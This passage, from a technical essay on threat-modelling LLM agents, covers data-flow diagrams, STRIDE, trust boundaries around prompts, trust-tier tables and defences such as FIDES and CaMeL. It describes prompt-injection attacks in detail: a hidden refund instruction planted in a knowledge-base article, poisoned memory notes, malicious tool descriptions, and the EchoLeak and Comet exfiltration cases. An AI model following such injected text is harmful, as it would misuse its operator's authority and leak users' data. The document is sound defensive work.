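| 2018 experiment | 0.62 | 0.58 | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| 2022 replication | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2.50 | 3.57 |

Working per element did slightly better in the first experiment and slightly worse in the second, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The first experiment did find a significant difference in recall, which the replication did not measure. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were close enough to call equivalent, but the data could not establish that. Teams using the same variant differed far more than the variants did, with precision ranging from 0 to more than 0.8. Some teams scored low because they listed threats without describing them, and the markers counted those threats as wrong. One such list had 70 entries, 7 of them correct.

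These participants were all students, and professionals may well make fewer mistakes. But the two teams of vehicle-software experts also used STRIDE, and their lists shared only about a third of the threats.

### Whether the diagram itself helps

In those studies, participants had to draw a diagram before they could use it. Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, tested the effect of giving people a finished one. They recruited 24 master's students from a software security course for two sessions in successive weeks. Each student answered six questions about one application in the first week and about a similar application in the second. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups, giving one group a diagram in the first week only and the other in the second week only.

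The students always had the source code and a short written description. The diagrams marked security mechanisms, such as encryption, and linked each item to the code that proved it was there. A program can extract such diagrams from the code.

Students scored an average of 6.75 out of 9 with a diagram and 4.79 without, a statistically significant gain of 41%. They took about the same time, averaging 35 minutes with the diagram and 34 without. The largest gain was on a question about which other services a particular service connects to, where the average doubled from 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2. Students without a diagram had to recognise several ways of making a connection in Java code, while the others could follow the arrows. The diagram made almost no difference when students had to say which service handled authorisation, probably because the answer was clear from that service's name.

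Students also had to point to code that supported each answer, and the diagram did not help with this overall. The average evidence score was 3.08 out of 9 without a diagram and 2.71 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some students seem to have taken the answer from the diagram without looking for the supporting code. Those who said they used the links to the code for more than half of the questions had evidence scores about four times as high as those who used them less.

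In that last comparison, students chose whether to use the links instead of being assigned at random. The more careful students may have chosen to use them, and would have found better evidence anyway. The links also served as the answer key for marking the evidence, so anyone who followed them was likely to score well. The links are still useful because reviewers can follow them to check an answer instead of trusting the diagram, but the experiment cannot show how much a company would gain by requiring every reviewer to use them.

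The questions were about facts of the applications, such as a port number or whether a connection was encrypted. Participants did not have to find threats or give a verdict. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a diagram helps inexperienced people understand a system quickly, but only indirect evidence that it improves a review.

A diagram seems to help less once somebody has already described the threats. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, published a registered report, which sets out an experiment's design and analysis before the main data collection so that the researchers cannot adjust them to suit the results. They plan to have practitioners sort real threats from invented ones. In a pilot, 41 students did this for ten real and ten invented threats, and some of them had a diagram, advice from the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo,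 or both:

| Help | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Invented threats accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The students with a diagram did no better than those without, and perhaps slightly worse, but each group had only about ten members. Advice from GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, made students more willing to accept any threat, real or not.

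No results from the practitioners appear to have been published. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with 98 students in two countries. Participants thought DFDs were useful, but having one alongside a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, made no significant difference to how well they told real threats from invented ones. The sequence diagram may already have given them the information they needed. In the pilot, each threat came with a description, its assumptions and the components it affected, which may also have provided that information.

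### Why two people draw the same system differently

A fixed table can give two reviewers the same questions only if they start from the same diagram. Diagrams drawn separately will differ, partly because DFDs have no single standard. Some of the variation is harmless, such as whether data stores are drawn as drums, which Microsoft's *Security Briefs* recommends, or as parallel lines, which the writer's own team uses. Disagreement about what belongs in the diagram matters more. Schneider and colleagues cite research on software teams in which engineers were unsure what to include and how finely to divide it.

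An experiment shows how much the choice of symbols can affect the threats people find. In *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) asked students to analyse a wearable robot that sits on the user's shoulders and acts as a voice assistant and health monitor. Some students used an ordinary data-flow diagram, and others used an extended version with two more elements, one for sensors and other links to the physical world, and one for interfaces such as Bluetooth and USB. The study had 41 participants, but another group used different software, so the comparison covers only 26 people.

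With the ordinary notation, three students drew the robot's microphone as a process, two drew it as an external entity, and most left it out. With the extended notation, 93% drew it, all with the same symbol. That group also found more relevant attacks, 49.9 on average against 27.3. Nearly all the extra attacks concerned the new elements, and the two groups did about equally well on everything else.

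The new symbols may not explain the whole difference, because the software also let the extended group pick a ready-made microphone, loudspeaker and Bluetooth connection from a list, which would have reminded them to include these parts. Liebl and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed further groups to separate the two effects. Either way, people were more likely to draw a part, and to draw it the same way, when the notation or the tool had a specific element for it. The ordinary notation has none for a prompt or a model's memory, so reviewers of AI systems have to agree on how to draw them.

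Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling: Are Data Flow Diagrams Enough?*, argue that DFDs are too simple for security work because they do not adequately show security concepts, the data itself, levels of abstraction or where the software runs. They would prefer a dedicated language for threat modelling. Others want to keep the diagrams plain, so that anyone can read them, and put further detail in separate documents. Schneider and colleagues favour adding detail to the diagrams because their students coped well with annotated ones. However, they did not test plain diagrams for comparison, and some students said they had not understood the annotations.

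Even an annotated diagram usually shows only the controls that exist. If flow 6 has no note about a limit on refunds, there may be no limit, or the person drawing may not have looked for one. Schneider and colleagues consider this ambiguity the hardest of the open problems they identified. Their students were better at recognising unencrypted connections when they had a diagram, but it is only safe to infer that an unmarked connection is unencrypted if the diagram marks every encrypted one. Reviewers can avoid the ambiguity by marking each control they care about as present, absent or not checked.

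People also choose different levels of detail. In the newspaper study, the three student teams that analysed the whole system agreed closely, drawing it with 23, 23 and 26 elements, but they had worked from an existing deployment diagram and had instructions for converting it. Without such guidance, one reviewer of the support agent might merge the prompt builder, the model and the tool runner into one process called "assistant". Flows 5, 6 and 10 would no longer appear on the diagram, leaving 42 questions instead of 63. Another reviewer might add the publishing software that article authors use, and the extra process and flow would raise the count from 63 to 72.

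None of these drawings is wrong, but the coarsest one does not show the point where the tool runner could reject the model's refund request. A written rule about detail would remove much of the variation. The company could require a separate process for every component that makes a decision or runs with its own permissions. Both reviewers would then have to draw flow 6.

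## Drawing models, prompts, memory and tools

A reviewer can misjudge flow 6, even when it is on the diagram, by treating the model like any other process. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, so any flow into it may steer any flow out of it. In ordinary software, an input usually has a limited effect, and the reviewer can find the limit by reading the code. For example, a program that prints delivery labels copies the customer's address onto the label, so a strange address may spoil the label but won't cancel the order.

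*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an agent's action at step *t* as a random draw from the model *f*, given everything in its context:

$$a_t \sim f(p,\ \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1},\ M_t)$$

Here *p* is the user's request, Tr is the record of earlier actions and their results, and *M* is the memory, which in this framework includes the system prompt. All three are inputs to the same function. In the support agent, an article about late deliveries should affect only the wording of the reply (flow 11), but it can also affect the request for a tool (flow 6), and an ordinary diagram has the same arrows in both cases.

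### A boundary around the prompt

Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that AI systems collapse trust boundaries, meaning that they blend data, tools and agents that conventional software keeps apart. Unsafe input can arrive through prompts, plug-ins, retrieved data, model updates, memory and outside services. This makes it hard to enforce rules about who may see the data or what it is for. For example, a customer note might carry a label restricting it to the billing team. Once the prompt builder has copied the note into the prompt, the label is only text, which the model may or may not follow.

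Microsoft advises treating the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary, because trust assumptions build up unnoticed wherever code retrieves, transforms, stores and reuses context. A team can show this boundary as a dotted line around the prompt, since it can't draw one through the middle. Microsoft would also treat every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. *Silent Egress* (2026) puts the boundary in the same place, at the code that merges trusted instructions and untrusted web content into one sequence.

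This boundary shows reviewers that the text inside is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source, and that other code has to check whatever comes out. It does not keep anything out, since the prompt builder has to let text in. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, Brauchler (2024) goes further and advises designers to treat the model itself as a potential attacker and give it no access to anything they would deny an attacker.

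### Six drawing rules

The first rule is to draw the prompt builder as its own process, because it is the last place where the sources are still separate and ordinary code can label a passage or leave it out.

Each source of context also needs its own flow. The support agent's diagram already has separate flows for emails, articles, notes and tool results, but it omits the system prompt and the tool descriptions, which explain to the model what each tool does. In *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, a talk at the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, Christian Schneider counts tool descriptions as potentially hostile input. One of his examples is a tool that supposedly checks a program for outdated components. Its description contains instructions for the model to read files of passwords and pass their contents to the tool, on the pretext of a security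 audit. A supplier can also change a description after the team has approved it.

Memory should appear as a data store with its writers and readers. According to *MemLineage* (2026), either the program that runs the agent or the agent itself may write entries, and a search later copies some of them into a prompt. In the support agent, the arrow into the customer notes comes from the tool runner, but the model chose the words and may have taken them from an email. The team should therefore record where the words came from as well as which program saved them. The source matters because untrusted text in memory outlives the session in which it arrived and can influence which tools the agent picks later, even when the system's policies are in a separate, protected part of memory (*From Storage to Steering*, 2026).

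The team should label each tool with the identity it acts under, because that account's permissions determine how much damage a bad request can do. The support agent issues refunds through the company's account with the payment service. That account can refund any order, which a customer can't do directly but may be able to do through the agent. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into misusing its authority. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* treats this as a trust boundary problem, because the agent's account may cross boundaries that the user could not. A teaching exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has students draw a separate trust boundary between the agent and each tool. *ToolMinimize* (2026) calls such a boundary semi-trusted, since the agent's operator chooses the tool but another organisation runs it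 under its own data policies.

Drawing an AI system's tools can show testers where to attack, as in an audit of the Comet web browser. Comet's maker, Perplexity, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser's AI assistant before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the testers divided the system into the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They found that the assistant's tools, such as those for fetching pages and searching the browsing history, created data paths between the two. They used these paths to build attacks that sent a user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user asked for a summary of a web page. No second team worked without the diagram, so it is unclear how many of the flaws the testers would have found anyway.

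Where a person has to approve an action, the diagram should mark the flow that the approval can stop and the program that enforces the approval. An instruction in the system prompt to ask a manager first does not count as enforcement, because the model may skip it. Nobody approves the support agent's refunds, so the team writes "no approval" on flow 8. If the company adds an approver, the diagram should also show what that person sees, because a manager who reads only the model's summary of a case relies on text that the attacker may have influenced.

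The last rule is to draw other agents as external entities unless there is a reason to trust them. Christian Schneider describes a customer service system in which a triage agent talks to customers and a transaction agent can move money. A customer hides an instruction in a support ticket, the triage agent passes it on, and the transaction agent carries it out because it treats the triage agent as authoritative. Schneider would trust another agent only as much as the least trustworthy input it receives. However, the standard STRIDE table lists only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so if the company also runs the other agent, that agent needs its own diagram.

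### The support agent redrawn

By these rules, the support agent's diagram needs one more data store, for the system prompt and tool descriptions. Developers write to it (flow 12) and the prompt builder reads from it (flow 13). Adding this store, its two flows and the developers as an external entity raises the number of STRIDE questions from 63 to 74.

The more important change is a second dotted line, inside the company's line and around the prompt builder and the model. Seven flows cross it:

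| Flow | Data | Who may have chosen the words | Also crosses the company's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in | Email | Customer | Yes |
| 3, in | Articles | Employees and outside contributors | No |
| 4, in | Customer notes | Model, using text from any source | No |
| 10, in | Tool results | Tool runner and payment service | No |
| 13, in | System prompt and tool descriptions | Developers | No |
| 6, out | Request for a tool | Model | No |
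| 11, out | Reply | Model | Yes |

The ordinary diagram showed a boundary at only two of the seven. To see why that matters, follow the outside contributor's article about late deliveries:

1. The contributor saves the article with the hidden refund instruction (flow 2). The publishing software checks that the contributor is a registered author, which is true.
2. A customer writes in about a late parcel (flow 1). The search finds the article because it is about late parcels, and passes it to the prompt builder (flow 3).
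3. The prompt builder sends the model a prompt that includes the article (flow 5).
4. The model requests a full refund (flow 6). The request names a real order and is in the right format.
5. The tool runner instructs the payment service to pay (flow 8). The payment service checks that the instruction comes from the company's account, which it does.

On the ordinary diagram, the attack crosses a boundary when the article arrives and again when the refund instruction leaves, and it passes the check both times. The diagram lacks a boundary around the prompt, which the contributor's words cross at flow 3 before coming out as a refund request at flow 6. The company could leave outsiders' articles out of the prompt at flow 3 whenever the refund tool is available, or it could have the tool runner at flow 6 refuse any refund that the order records don't support, whatever text the model has read.

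The model might also save a note that the customer is entitled to refunds without checks (flow 7). If an editor corrects the article the next day, the note will still be there, and the prompt builder will include it the next time this customer writes (flow 4).

### Zones, boundaries and layers

Several published methods offer ready-made ways to divide an AI system. Christian Schneider's TROOPERS talk uses five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) draw eight trust boundaries in a healthcare assistant that answers medical questions using patients' records: User, Healthcare Platform, External Resources, Orchestrator, LLM Interaction, External Communication, Model Management and Data Logging.

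The researcher Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. Its seven layers are the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem.

The support agent fits into them roughly like this:

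| Part | Zone | Nearest healthcare boundary | MAESTRO layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Input surfaces | User | Agent ecosystem |
| Knowledge base | Input surfaces | Healthcare Platform | Data operations |
| Prompt builder | Planning and reasoning | Orchestrator | Agent frameworks |
| Model | Planning and reasoning | LLM Interaction | Foundation model |
| Tool runner | Tool execution | Orchestrator | Agent frameworks |
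| Customer notes | Memory and state | Orchestrator | Data operations |
| Payment service | Tool execution | External Resources | Agent ecosystem |

Only the five zones group the prompt builder with the model and keep the tool runner separate, which matches the line around the prompt. They also include set questions for each crossing between zones, such as whether unchecked tool output can reach permanent memory. Reviewers should reword these questions before using them. In the talk, any answer other than "yes" counts as a gap, but "yes" is the dangerous answer to some of the questions, including the one about memory, so two reviewers could follow the same checklist and record opposite results.

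MAESTRO's layers group components by type of technology and give little information about trust. The customer and the payment service share a layer, although the company trusts them for different things. The layers are more useful for checking that nobody has forgotten the logging or the servers. Reviewers using the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* also go through seven set patterns to find attacks that span layers. The refund attack follows one of these patterns, which runs from poisoned data through an agent's action to the wider ecosystem.

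### Whether flows inside a boundary are safe

In the healthcare study, Nagaraja and Bahsi treated flows that cross a boundary as potential attack paths and assumed that flows inside a boundary were secure, because the parts there trust each other. This assumption saves work, but reviewers who applied it to the support agent's ordinary diagram would skip six of the eleven flows, including three of the five that carry the refund attack.

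The study's own results are evidence against it. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it. In one branch, an attacker targets the orchestrator, the component that plans tasks, prepares prompts and calls outside services. The attacker adds malicious tasks or corrupts the memory that later decisions rely on, and the harm spreads through flows inside the orchestrator's boundary.

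Nagaraja and Bahsi say that these attacks often require internal access, which could support the assumption, since reviewers might catch the attacker at the boundary. They rate the attacks' likelihood at only 2 to 3 out of 5, against 4 for prompt injection. But another risk on their list needs no intruder. If the system fails to keep sessions apart, one patient's information can leak into another's and lead to the wrong advice. They rate this risk's likelihood and impact at 3 each. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they had not yet asked outside experts to check them.

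Better boundaries help, but a flow that crosses none of them can still be dangerous. In the redrawn diagram of the support agent, flow 7 saves the poisoned note but crosses neither dotted line, because the tool runner and the customer notes are both inside the company's line and outside the prompt's. A reviewer should skip an internal flow only after establishing who could have chosen the words in it.

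### Whether STRIDE is enough for agents

Critics of STRIDE say it misses attacks like the refund attack, in which every check passes. Christian Schneider's main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers disclosed in June 2025 and Microsoft has since fixed. An attacker sent the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about recent emails, it retrieved the message and followed the instructions, putting private data into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's browser then sent the data to the attacker by trying to load the image.

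In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Christian Schneider (2026) imagines a STRIDE review of a similar assistant. The mailbox requires a login, the system filters retrieved text, only authorised people can change the system prompt, and the tools are on an approved list. Every component passes the review, but the attack still works because it uses each component as designed.

The example is weak evidence against STRIDE. The imagined reviewer passes the retrieval step because the system places "no direct trust in retrieved content", but the model follows instructions in that content. If the diagram had shown a trust boundary around the prompt, the reviewer would have had to ask what a hostile email could make the model write. The reviewer misdescribed the model, and a different list of threats would not correct that. Christian Schneider also writes that applying STRIDE to the whole attack path would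 expose the problem, and he recommends adding attack scenarios to STRIDE rather than abandoning it.

Shostack, who described Microsoft's threat modelling method in 2008, argues in *PHANTOM-B* (2026) that data-flow diagrams need no new symbols for language models and that STRIDE still applies to the entire system. But Shostack accepts that STRIDE may not always cover threats specific to language models, and offers eight extra prompts for finding threats in those parts, starting with prompt injection. There is still a risk that diagrams will leave out trust boundaries. Shostack describes a student who called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" although it had none.

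Other proposals change STRIDE itself. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh threat type for attacks on agents, while *STRIDE-AI* (2026) reinterprets the existing six, so that elevation of privilege includes tricking a model into breaking its rules. Either change would remind a reviewer to consider prompt injection, but a new label on one component does not show how a threat there could affect the next.

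In *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes MAESTRO as building on STRIDE. Bishop Fox, a security firm, finds STRIDE sufficient for an agent that only looks things up in an internal database, where replacing the agent with ordinary software would hardly change the threats. For agents that call outside services, it recommends using both frameworks, because an agent can act as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

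Neither side bases its case on a controlled comparison. The closest evidence comes from *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, in which Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed for AI systems to one that a small company used to process customers' emails and write market reports. The system's diagram had 10 processes and 27 flows. The researchers compared the threats they found with nine relevant categories from OWASP's list for LLM applications. The STRIDE-based method covered three categories and missed prompt injection. The other two each covered four, including prompt injection.

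All three methods missed excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs) and improper output handling (acting on its output without checking it). Those two weaknesses let the contributor's article trigger a refund. The STRIDE-based method also used its own catalogue of AI attacks, so its failure to find prompt injection is as much evidence against that catalogue as against the six threat types. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues examined only the AI processes and the flows directly attached to them, which may have made weaknesses further along harder to see.

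STRIDE is therefore worth keeping for agents, along with a separate search for chains. Reviewers can make that search repeatable by listing every route through the prompt from a source of text to an effect. In the support agent, text enters from five sources (emails, articles, notes, tool results and the developers' instructions) and can have three effects (a reply, a new note or a refund), which makes 15 routes. Two reviewers can check each route separately, for example by asking whether the author of an article can cause a refund. Because notes are both a source and an effect, reviewers can also join two routes to find an attack that lasts beyond one session. For example, an article could lead the agent to write a note, and that note could later cause a refund.

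## Trust-tier tables

Once reviewers have listed the routes through the prompt, they have to decide which ones are acceptable. One reviewer might say that an article's author should never be able to cause a refund, while another might allow it for authors on the company's staff. A trust-tier table settles such questions before the review starts. It assigns a tier, or ranked level of trust, to every input source, component and action. It also records who can change each source and what that source may influence. An action's tier is the lowest level of trust at which the agent may take that action without asking a person.

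The term "trust-tier table" is not standard. The security firm NCC Group writes about trust zones, and computer scientists usually speak of integrity labels. Some teams use only two lists, one for what is trusted and one for what is not. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), for example, lists the compiler and the program that runs the agent's code as trusted. It lists the cloud-hosted model, all the code the model writes and anything read from outside as untrusted.

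### Trust levels and integrity levels

OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a page in the foundation's archived wiki, defines trust levels as the access rights that an application grants to external entities. Its example is a college library website with nine levels, from an anonymous visitor to the account that can write to the database. The page lists the levels that may use each entry point and asset, so a reviewer can see that only librarians and website administrators may create users. The format is still in use in Batista (2025), *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, which has a table of entry points and trust levels for an application at a Portuguese research institute.

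The numbers on OWASP's trust levels are labels and don't show how trusted someone is. A visitor who has logged in is level 2, and one whose login failed is level 3. The levels cover who may use each part of the system, but not what happens to the text those people leave there. For example, an outside contributor may be allowed to edit the support agent's article about late deliveries, and any harm comes later, when the model reads the edited article.

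The idea that ranks follow the data comes from the integrity model Kenneth Biba published in 1977. In its strict form, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. In the low-water-mark version, a program may read anything, but its level then drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. Trust-tier tables for agents follow the low-water-mark version because a support agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

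*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) points out that a useful agent breaks the classical rule by design. For example, it pays the amount stated on an invoice that an attacker may have written. Programmers normally allow for such cases by endorsement, which means marking where untrusted data may count as trusted. But an agent works out its behaviour afresh for each task, so somebody would have to write new exceptions each time. A trust-tier table is a compromise in which the team writes one rule for each kind of action and applies it to every task.

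### The rules for trust and secrecy

Let *C* be everything in the model's prompt, also called its context. The tier of the context is the lowest tier of anything in it:

$$\mathrm{tier}(C) = \min_{x \in C}\ \mathrm{tier}(x)$$

The agent may take an action *a* unaided only if the context's tier is at least the tier that the action requires:

$$\mathrm{tier}(C) \ge \mathrm{required}(a)$$

The minimum is a cautious choice. Nobody can reliably tell which passages of a prompt influenced a model's output, so the rule assumes that all of them did. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule with two tiers, trusted and untrusted. Information-flow control means labelling data and checking the labels before the data can be sent anywhere or trigger an action.

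Secrecy runs the other way. A mixture of trusted and untrusted text is as untrustworthy as its worst part, but a mixture of public and secret text is as secret as its most secret part. Costa and colleagues label each text with the people who may read it. If A, B and C may read one text, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read something derived from both:

$$\mathrm{readers}(C) = \bigcap_{x \in C} \mathrm{readers}(x)$$

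The agent may send a message only if every recipient is in that set. The table therefore needs a separate column for secrecy. A single ranking can't correctly place both an outsider's published article, which is public but untrusted, and the company's fraud-detection rules, which are trusted but secret.

### The table for the support agent

The support agent needs four tiers: operator (3), staff (2), signed-in customer (1) and open source (0). Here "open source" means text that anyone outside the company could have written. The flow numbers match those on the diagram.

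| Source or component | Who can change it | Tier | What it may influence unaided | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions (flow 13) | Developers | 3 | Every action | Anyone |
| Staff articles (flow 3) | Support staff | 2 | Every action | Anyone |
| Outside contributors' articles (flow 3) | Registered authors | 0 | Replies and notes | Anyone |
| Email from a signed-in customer (flow 1) | That customer | 1 | Replies, notes and small refunds | That customer and staff |
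| Any other email (flow 1) | Anyone | 0 | Replies and notes | The sender and staff |
| Customer notes (flow 4) | Tool runner, at the model's request | That of the context each note came from | Whatever that tier allows | That customer and staff |
| Payment results (flow 10) | Payment service | 2 | Every action | That customer and staff |
| Prompt builder and tool runner | Developers | 3 | Every action | Developers |
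| Model | Developers choose it, but any text in the prompt can steer it | That of its context | Whatever that tier allows | Not applicable |

| Action | Tier required | If the context's tier is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer (flow 11) | 0 | Cannot happen |
| Save a note (flow 7) | 0 | Cannot happen |
| Refund up to £20 on the customer's own order (flow 8) | 1 | A member of staff decides |
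| Any larger refund (flow 8) | 2 | A member of staff decides |

Each source gets the tier of the least trusted party who can change it. Two reviewers can check the tier against the system's access settings, which are more reliable than their impressions of the source. Some sources need several rows because different parties write different fields. In a bank transaction, for instance, the bank records the date, but the payer writes the subject line. If a signed-in customer's email includes a forwarded message from a stranger, the team still has to decide whether the customer vouches for that message.

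Reviewers can also disagree about how much to trust the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* treats it as a possible attacker regardless of what it has read. Costa and colleagues trust it until untrusted data enters its context, and the support agent's table uses the same rule. A team that does not trust the model itself would give it a fixed low tier.

Suppose a signed-in customer emails to ask for £15 back because a parcel is late. The prompt contains the system prompt (3), a staff article (2) and the email (1), so the context's tier is 1. A small refund requires tier 1, so the tool runner pays once it has checked the order. If the search also returns the outside contributor's article, the tier becomes min(3, 2, 1, 0) = 0, and the tool runner holds the refund until a person approves it. This happens without any software detecting the hidden instruction, and a harmless article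 by the same contributor would also have held up the refund.

The readers column catches different mistakes. If the prompt builder accidentally includes another customer's notes, only staff may read anything derived from the prompt, so the reply cannot go out. The system prompt must contain no secrets for the same reason. Secrets would restrict it, and every reply derived from it, to staff, so the agent could never answer a customer.

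Neither column protects the company from lies. Dongol's example is an agent asked to pay an invoice that contains the instruction "change the payee to Mallory". Obeying that instruction gives the attacker nothing new, because an invoice that named Mallory as payee would have had the same result. A customer can likewise claim that a parcel is late when it isn't, so small refunds still depend on the order records.

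### Notes must keep their tier

The poisoned note that this customer is entitled to refunds without checks also needs a tier. The tool runner, a tier 3 component, writes the note, so a programmer might well give it tier 3. A week later the customer writes again. The prompt now contains the system prompt (3), the note (3) and the email (1), so the context's tier is 1. The small refund goes through. The contributor's article is no longer in the prompt, but the note carries the attack at a higher tier than the article had.

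If the note keeps tier 0, the tier of the context it came from, the later refund waits for a person, as the first one did. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends testing for this kind of attack by checking that stored context cannot silently redirect sensitive actions.

The drawback of the correct label is that the agent may save a tier 0 note after reading a single outside article, and every later conversation that loads the note then falls to tier 0 as well. The prompt builder can leave such notes out, or a staff member can check a note and raise its tier.

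### When the labels sink

Adding text to a context can lower its tier but never raise it. The longer an agent works, and the more it reads, the less it may do unaided. Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with planted prompt injections for testing security. They ran the language model GPT-4o as an ordinary agent, then as the same agent with labels and checks, and finally in FIDES, their own system, which hides untrusted text from the model where it can. Without any attacks, the agents completed these percentages of the tasks:

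| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks cut the ordinary agent's banking score by more than half, because many banking tasks involve reading a file and then taking a consequential action. Travel was the exception, because most of its tools remain available in an untrusted context. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden text. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

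In return, the checks stopped every attack on both agents. Without them, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The checks therefore provide the guarantee, and hiding text mainly makes the agent more useful when they are on.

The zeros may not carry over to a company's own system, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a company has no such list of future attacks. If its table puts outsiders' articles in the staff tier by mistake, the tool runner will apply the rules correctly and still pay the refund.

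### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

One way to stop trust labels from dropping is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model has the tools, and only a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. NCC Group points out that both can be instances of the same model with different permissions. Ordinary code passes work between them and replaces the quarantined model's output with a placeholder, so the privileged model can refer to a summary, for example, without reading it.

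In the support agent, the quarantined model could read the articles and write the reply, while the privileged model would read only the signed-in customer's email and the order record. The context for the refund decision would then stay at tier 1, no matter who wrote the articles.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns this pattern into a program. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes Python code that sets out the steps. The quarantined model extracts or summarises the information the steps need. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the third part, an interpreter that runs the code, tracks where each value came from and checks the security policies before each tool call. An injected instruction can change a value or make the program take a branch it already contains, but it cannot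 add a step.

The newest figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both older models, accounted for nearly all of the successes without CaMeL. The researchers turned CaMeL's security policies off, so the result shows the value of separating the plan from the data but not how well the policies work.

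CaMeL also lowered the agents' success rate on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. The drop was 21.6 percentage points on average and 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write code to handle data it has never seen.

Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL relied on untrusted text being labelled as trusted. In one demonstration, an orchestrating agent obtained a summary of a database of job applicants and put it into its instructions to a second agent, which could send messages. The second agent treated its instructions as trusted, so an injection hidden in the database reached its privileged model, which emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing untrusted values between agents in a separate channel with their labels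 attached, and no attack then succeeded. The fix lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

### Passing on restricted values

The privileged model sometimes needs information from untrusted text to choose the next step. NCC Group advises passing only safe types across the boundary, such as a whole number or a choice from a fixed list, because neither can contain an instruction. Ordinary code must check the type, rather than a language model, because the attacker's text could manipulate that model too.

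Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that should create a calendar entry if an email asks for a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, which limits the email's influence on the plan to one bit. They left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it, so the FIDES scores don't measure how well it works.

A restricted value can still be false. If the quarantined model reads an article and reports how many days must pass before a parcel counts as late, someone who contributes to the article could change the answer to 0, and every parcel would count as late. A refund amount could be falsified in the same way. The team should therefore consider what harm the worst permitted value could do, and have the tool runner reject values outside a sensible range.

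### Asking a person

When the context's tier is too low for an action, a person can approve the action. Too many requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people click "approve" without reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the agent should sometimes ask a person to endorse the data instead, which raises its tier. In the paper's example, an email lists ten jobs, and a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

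Endorsement would suit the knowledge base. An editor could check a contributor's article once and move it to the staff tier, and the agent could then use it in thousands of conversations. The endorsement should apply only to the version the editor read. Otherwise the contributor could add the refund instruction the next day.

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can ask for endorsements and knows the labels and rules, so it can plan around them. They compared it with three others on AgentDojo, using GPT-5:

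| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
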